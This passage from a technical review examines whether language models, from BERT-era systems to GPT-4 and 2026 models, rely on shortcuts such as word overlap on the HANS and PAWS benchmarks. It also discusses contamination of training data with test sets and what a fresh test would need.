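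Prompting was also unreliable. With MNLI examples in the prompt, the largest model averaged 56.7% on HANS but reached 72.3% with the best set of examples. Results from a single prompt can therefore be as misleading as results from a single fine-tuning run.

These results come from models given only 16 examples, too few to contain much of MNLI's bias, so they do not contradict the findings on full-scale fine-tuning. The PAWS-QQP results are not very informative, because the largest prompted model averaged only 42.0% on QQP itself, less than the 63% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

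### GPT-4 and other chat models in 2024

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight chat models on 3,000 pairs from each part of HANS. They prompted the models without examples, with three MNLI examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows their results for six of the models, averaged over the three parts. Each cell gives the percentage correct on entailed pairs, then on non-entailed pairs, with the gap in brackets. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

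| Model | No examples | Three examples | Step by step, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96 / 85 (81) | 94 / 88 (82) | 96 / 85 (81) |
| Gemini-Pro | 83 / 65 (47) | 95 / 53 (48) | 70 / 70 (40) |
| Mistral-7B | 54 / 82 (36) | 77 / 63 (40) | 77 / 72 (49) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65 / 61 (26) | 94 / 24 (18) | 73 / 57 (30) |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 98 / 16 (15) | 92 / 24 (17) | 55 / 58 (13) |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 69 / 43 (12) | 100 / 3 (3) | 72 / 47 (19) |

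GPT-4 did far better than the others. It got every non-entailed lexical overlap pair right without examples, but only 73.5% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. For LLaMA2-Chat-13B, it raised accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs from 0.8% to 41.7%. But accuracy on entailed constituent pairs fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, so the model got no better at telling the two apart and only stopped answering "entailment" by default. Reasoning did help Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-Chat-70B, but Gemini-Pro's gap shrank.

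A model's written reasoning can also repeat the error. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that "the professor recommended the bankers" restates the idea and that the two statements are syntactically identical.

They also report that larger LLaMA2 models rely more on shortcuts, but the gaps support this only weakly. Without examples in the prompt, the gap is 7 for the model with 7 billion weights, 15 for the one with 13 billion and 12 for the one with 70 billion. The largest model falls clearly behind only when the prompt contains examples.

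Without examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 74.3% on PAWS, GPT-4 64.2% and Gemini-Pro 47.4%, while the five open models scored between 49.5% and 52.0%. So many scores close to 50% suggest that the sample had equal numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases. If so, the 72% baseline for PAWS-QQP does not apply. All eight models did worse on PAWS than on QQP, and "duplicate" answers were more common.

### Shortcuts from the examples in a prompt

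Three examples made GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA2-Chat-70B much more likely to answer "entailment". The examples came from MNLI and probably contained no fully overlapping pair, so the models are unlikely to have learned the overlap heuristic from them. The examples more plausibly made the models favour "entailment" in general.

A model can learn a shortcut from a prompt whose examples all follow the same pattern. Si and colleagues showed this with GPT-3 on questions about which person a pronoun refers to. The right answer matched a gender stereotype about occupations in half the test questions and contradicted one in the other half.

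| Examples in the prompt | Stereotype right (%) | Stereotype wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, mixed | 89.2 | 81.1 |
| Only examples that match the stereotype | 93.4 | 42.4 |
| Only examples that contradict it | 50.8 | 80.8 |

These figures are for the harder questions, which cannot be answered from grammar alone. Sixteen one-sided examples were enough to create a large difference in either direction. With a balanced set, the difference rose from 8 to 21 points when all the examples that contradicted the stereotype came last.

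In another experiment, GPT-3 was given only example questions whose context did not settle the answer, each answered with a stereotype. It then got only 2.6% of such questions right, for which the correct answer was "unknown". An instruction to avoid stereotypes and choose "unknown" when information was missing raised this to 96.6%. But accuracy on questions that did have an answer fell from 97.3% to 51.5%, so the instruction mostly changed GPT-3's default answer from the stereotype to "unknown".

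### Preference-trained models

Many chat models also go through preference training, which trains them to favour the better of two responses to the same request. *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such methods, including the widely used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The table shows percentage accuracy for two models.

| Method | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat: MNLI | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat: HANS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: MNLI | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: HANS |
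|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.2 | 57.9 | 37.9 | 51.2 |
| Fairness Regularization | 80.3 | 54.2 | 79.2 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 58.4 | 66.6 | 92.5 | 99.0 |
| IPO | 81.2 | 77.9 | 64.8 | 97.7 |
| BCO | 64.4 | 86.1 | 64.7 | 86.8 |
| CPO | 84.1 | 85.7 | 65.1 | 96.9 |
| C2PO | 86.2 | 95.9 | 98.1 | 99.6 |

DPO's 51.2% on HANS is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the same model scored only 37.9% on MNLI, close to chance for three labels. The Fairness Regularization results are stronger evidence, since both models scored about 80% on MNLI and 54% on HANS. But Feng and colleagues don't report separate accuracies for entailed and non-entailed pairs, so even this pattern could have another cause.

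C2PO is their own method. For each training question, GPT-4o wrote one sound line of reasoning and one that reached a wrong answer through a named shortcut, such as word overlap. With $\Delta S$ for the model's preference for the sound version, the loss is

$$-\lambda\log\sigma(\Delta S)+(1-\lambda)\max(0,\,\delta-\Delta S)^2$$

The push from the first term weakens as the preference grows, while the second term keeps pushing until $\Delta S$ reaches $\delta$, which is set to 1. Because $\Delta S$ is defined as a tenth of the difference in average log-probability per token, that difference must reach 10 before the second term switches off, which will almost never happen in practice.

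The 99.6% score came after training on questions that included HANS pairs. Feng and colleagues kept these separate from the test pairs, but HANS sentences all follow the same few templates, so the test was not unfamiliar to the model. BERT also reached 100% after training on pairs from those templates. The paper also gives conflicting MNLI scores for the C2PO version of the DeepSeek model, 98.1% in one table and 65.9% in another. It reports 65.1% on HANS for GPT-4, while Yuan and colleagues' results average about 90%. Differences in prompt or model version might explain the GPT-4 figures, but a single published score is a poor guide to what such a model can do.

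In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) instead tested training methods on planted shortcuts. In one dataset, correct answers tended to contain an irrelevant date. They trained Llama models with 3 to 70 billion weights on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples had the shortcut. DPO and a related method did better than ordinary fine-tuning on arithmetic, but worse on most questions about a document. Accuracy often, but not always, fell when more examples had the shortcut. So the training method alone does not predict whether a model will pick up a shortcut.

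### Word overlap and sentence structure in newer models

Two studies from 2026 test related abilities without using HANS or PAWS. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, examined the vectors that models compute for whole sentences. They took an original sentence $a$, a paraphrase $p$, and a distractor $d$ that shares many words with $a$ but differs in meaning. A layer passes if the distances between its vectors satisfy

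$$\mathrm{dist}(a,p)<\min\{\mathrm{dist}(a,d),\ \mathrm{dist}(p,d)\}$$

In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, shared words still caused failures in the last layers, though fewer than in the middle ones. Instruction tuning helped mainly in the later layers. Models trained specifically to compare sentences were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but struggled when it changed only an attribute or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

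This finding matters for search engines and other programs that compare such vectors directly. It is weaker evidence about a model's answers, because a model can represent word overlap strongly and still use word order, as the experiments with BERT's attention heads showed.

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether models understand what a grammatical construction implies. For example, after "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", a model should rate "The one who provided the receipt is Gianna" as more plausible than the same sentence ending in "Nancy". The benchmark has about 43,000 items covering nine constructions, and people chose the intended answer on 96.7% of a sample. Many items have a version with the names swapped, so a model that always prefers the first name fails half the time.

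GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions correctly, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still failed on some. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5, because a GPT-5 model generated the example sentences. Oba and Sugawara also tested GPT-5 with prompts, but scored the open models by the probabilities they assigned to each sentence.

They also followed two OLMo 2 models through pre-training. The models first answered at random, then favoured answers based on cues such as the nearest name, and later relied on these cues less. Similarly, BERT and RoBERTa first follow the overlap heuristic on HANS and improve with longer fine-tuning. When made-up words replaced the content words, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell to slightly above chance on four constructions. Much of its success therefore depended on familiar vocabulary.

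### Current models and test data in training data

A limited search found no HANS or PAWS scores for the leading models of late 2026. The scores for GPT-3, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 are too old to show how those models would perform. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, a paper from September 2026, reports a HANS score for Llama 3.1 8B, but this is a small model from 2024. The model correctly classified 98.9% of the entailed pairs and 42.3% of the non-entailed pairs.

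Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, show that more recent models can still exploit other shortcuts in NLI data. They removed all nouns from the sentences and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{\text{accuracy without nouns}-\text{chance}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{chance}}$$

Seven large language models that answered directly, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3, kept 36 to 70% on MNLI. OLMo 3 32B, for example, would still label about 73% of MNLI correctly without any nouns. The seven models kept only 14 to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept similar shares on both, 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was the only reasoning model tested and answered only 400 questions per task.

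A high HANS or PAWS score from a current model would be hard to interpret, because both sets and their labels have been public since 2019 and developers may have trained on them unintentionally. PAWS may also be in the collections used for instruction tuning, such as Google's FLAN, which turn public datasets into instructions with answers. If so, PAWS is no longer an out-of-distribution test for models trained on those collections. A small amount of PAWS data would be enough to raise a model's score, since adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to BERT's training data was enough for it to do well on PAWS-QQP.

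Seeing benchmark text in training does not always help a model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found premises from 21% of MNLI items and about 70% of items in the first two rounds of ANLI, but at most 4% of long hypotheses. Models were no more robust on items whose premises were in the training text. However, a premise without its hypothesis and label reveals little about the answer, so this result does not show how training on complete HANS or PAWS pairs would affect a model.

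### What a fresh test would need

A new test needs constructions that HANS does not contain, or at least new ways of expressing the same relations. Changing only the words in the HANS templates would not be enough, because a model may have learned which label goes with each template. Each construction should appear with both labels, so that a model cannot infer the label from overlap or from the construction alone.

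Test sentences should be newer than the models' training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and discarded any that shared a 13-word sequence with OLMo's training text. Two models that they did not evaluate wrote the hypotheses, and 14 volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers. They kept only the 368 pairs on which all the labels agreed. On these new pairs, too, all eight evaluated models were more robust when the hypotheses followed MNLI's style than when the writing models were told to avoid its best-known clues.

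A new test set with exchanged names and made-up words, as in *CxMP*, would help show whether a model uses sentence structure or guesses from what usually happens. A new paraphrase set also needs swaps that preserve the meaning. Otherwise, a model could answer "not a paraphrase" for every swap and be right.

The test should use several prompts, with and without examples, and report accuracy on each label. Researchers with access to a model's answer probabilities can also correct for a general preference for one answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract each answer's average score over the whole test before choosing the highest. When nouns were removed from MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, and this correction raised its $R$ from 22 to 49.

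A new test set can be fairly small. In one of Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on 50 random HANS pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full evaluation set during fine-tuning. Comparing constructions takes more pairs, because even 100 per label and construction leave a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. The pairs should also stay private, since they could enter the training data of later models if published with their labels.
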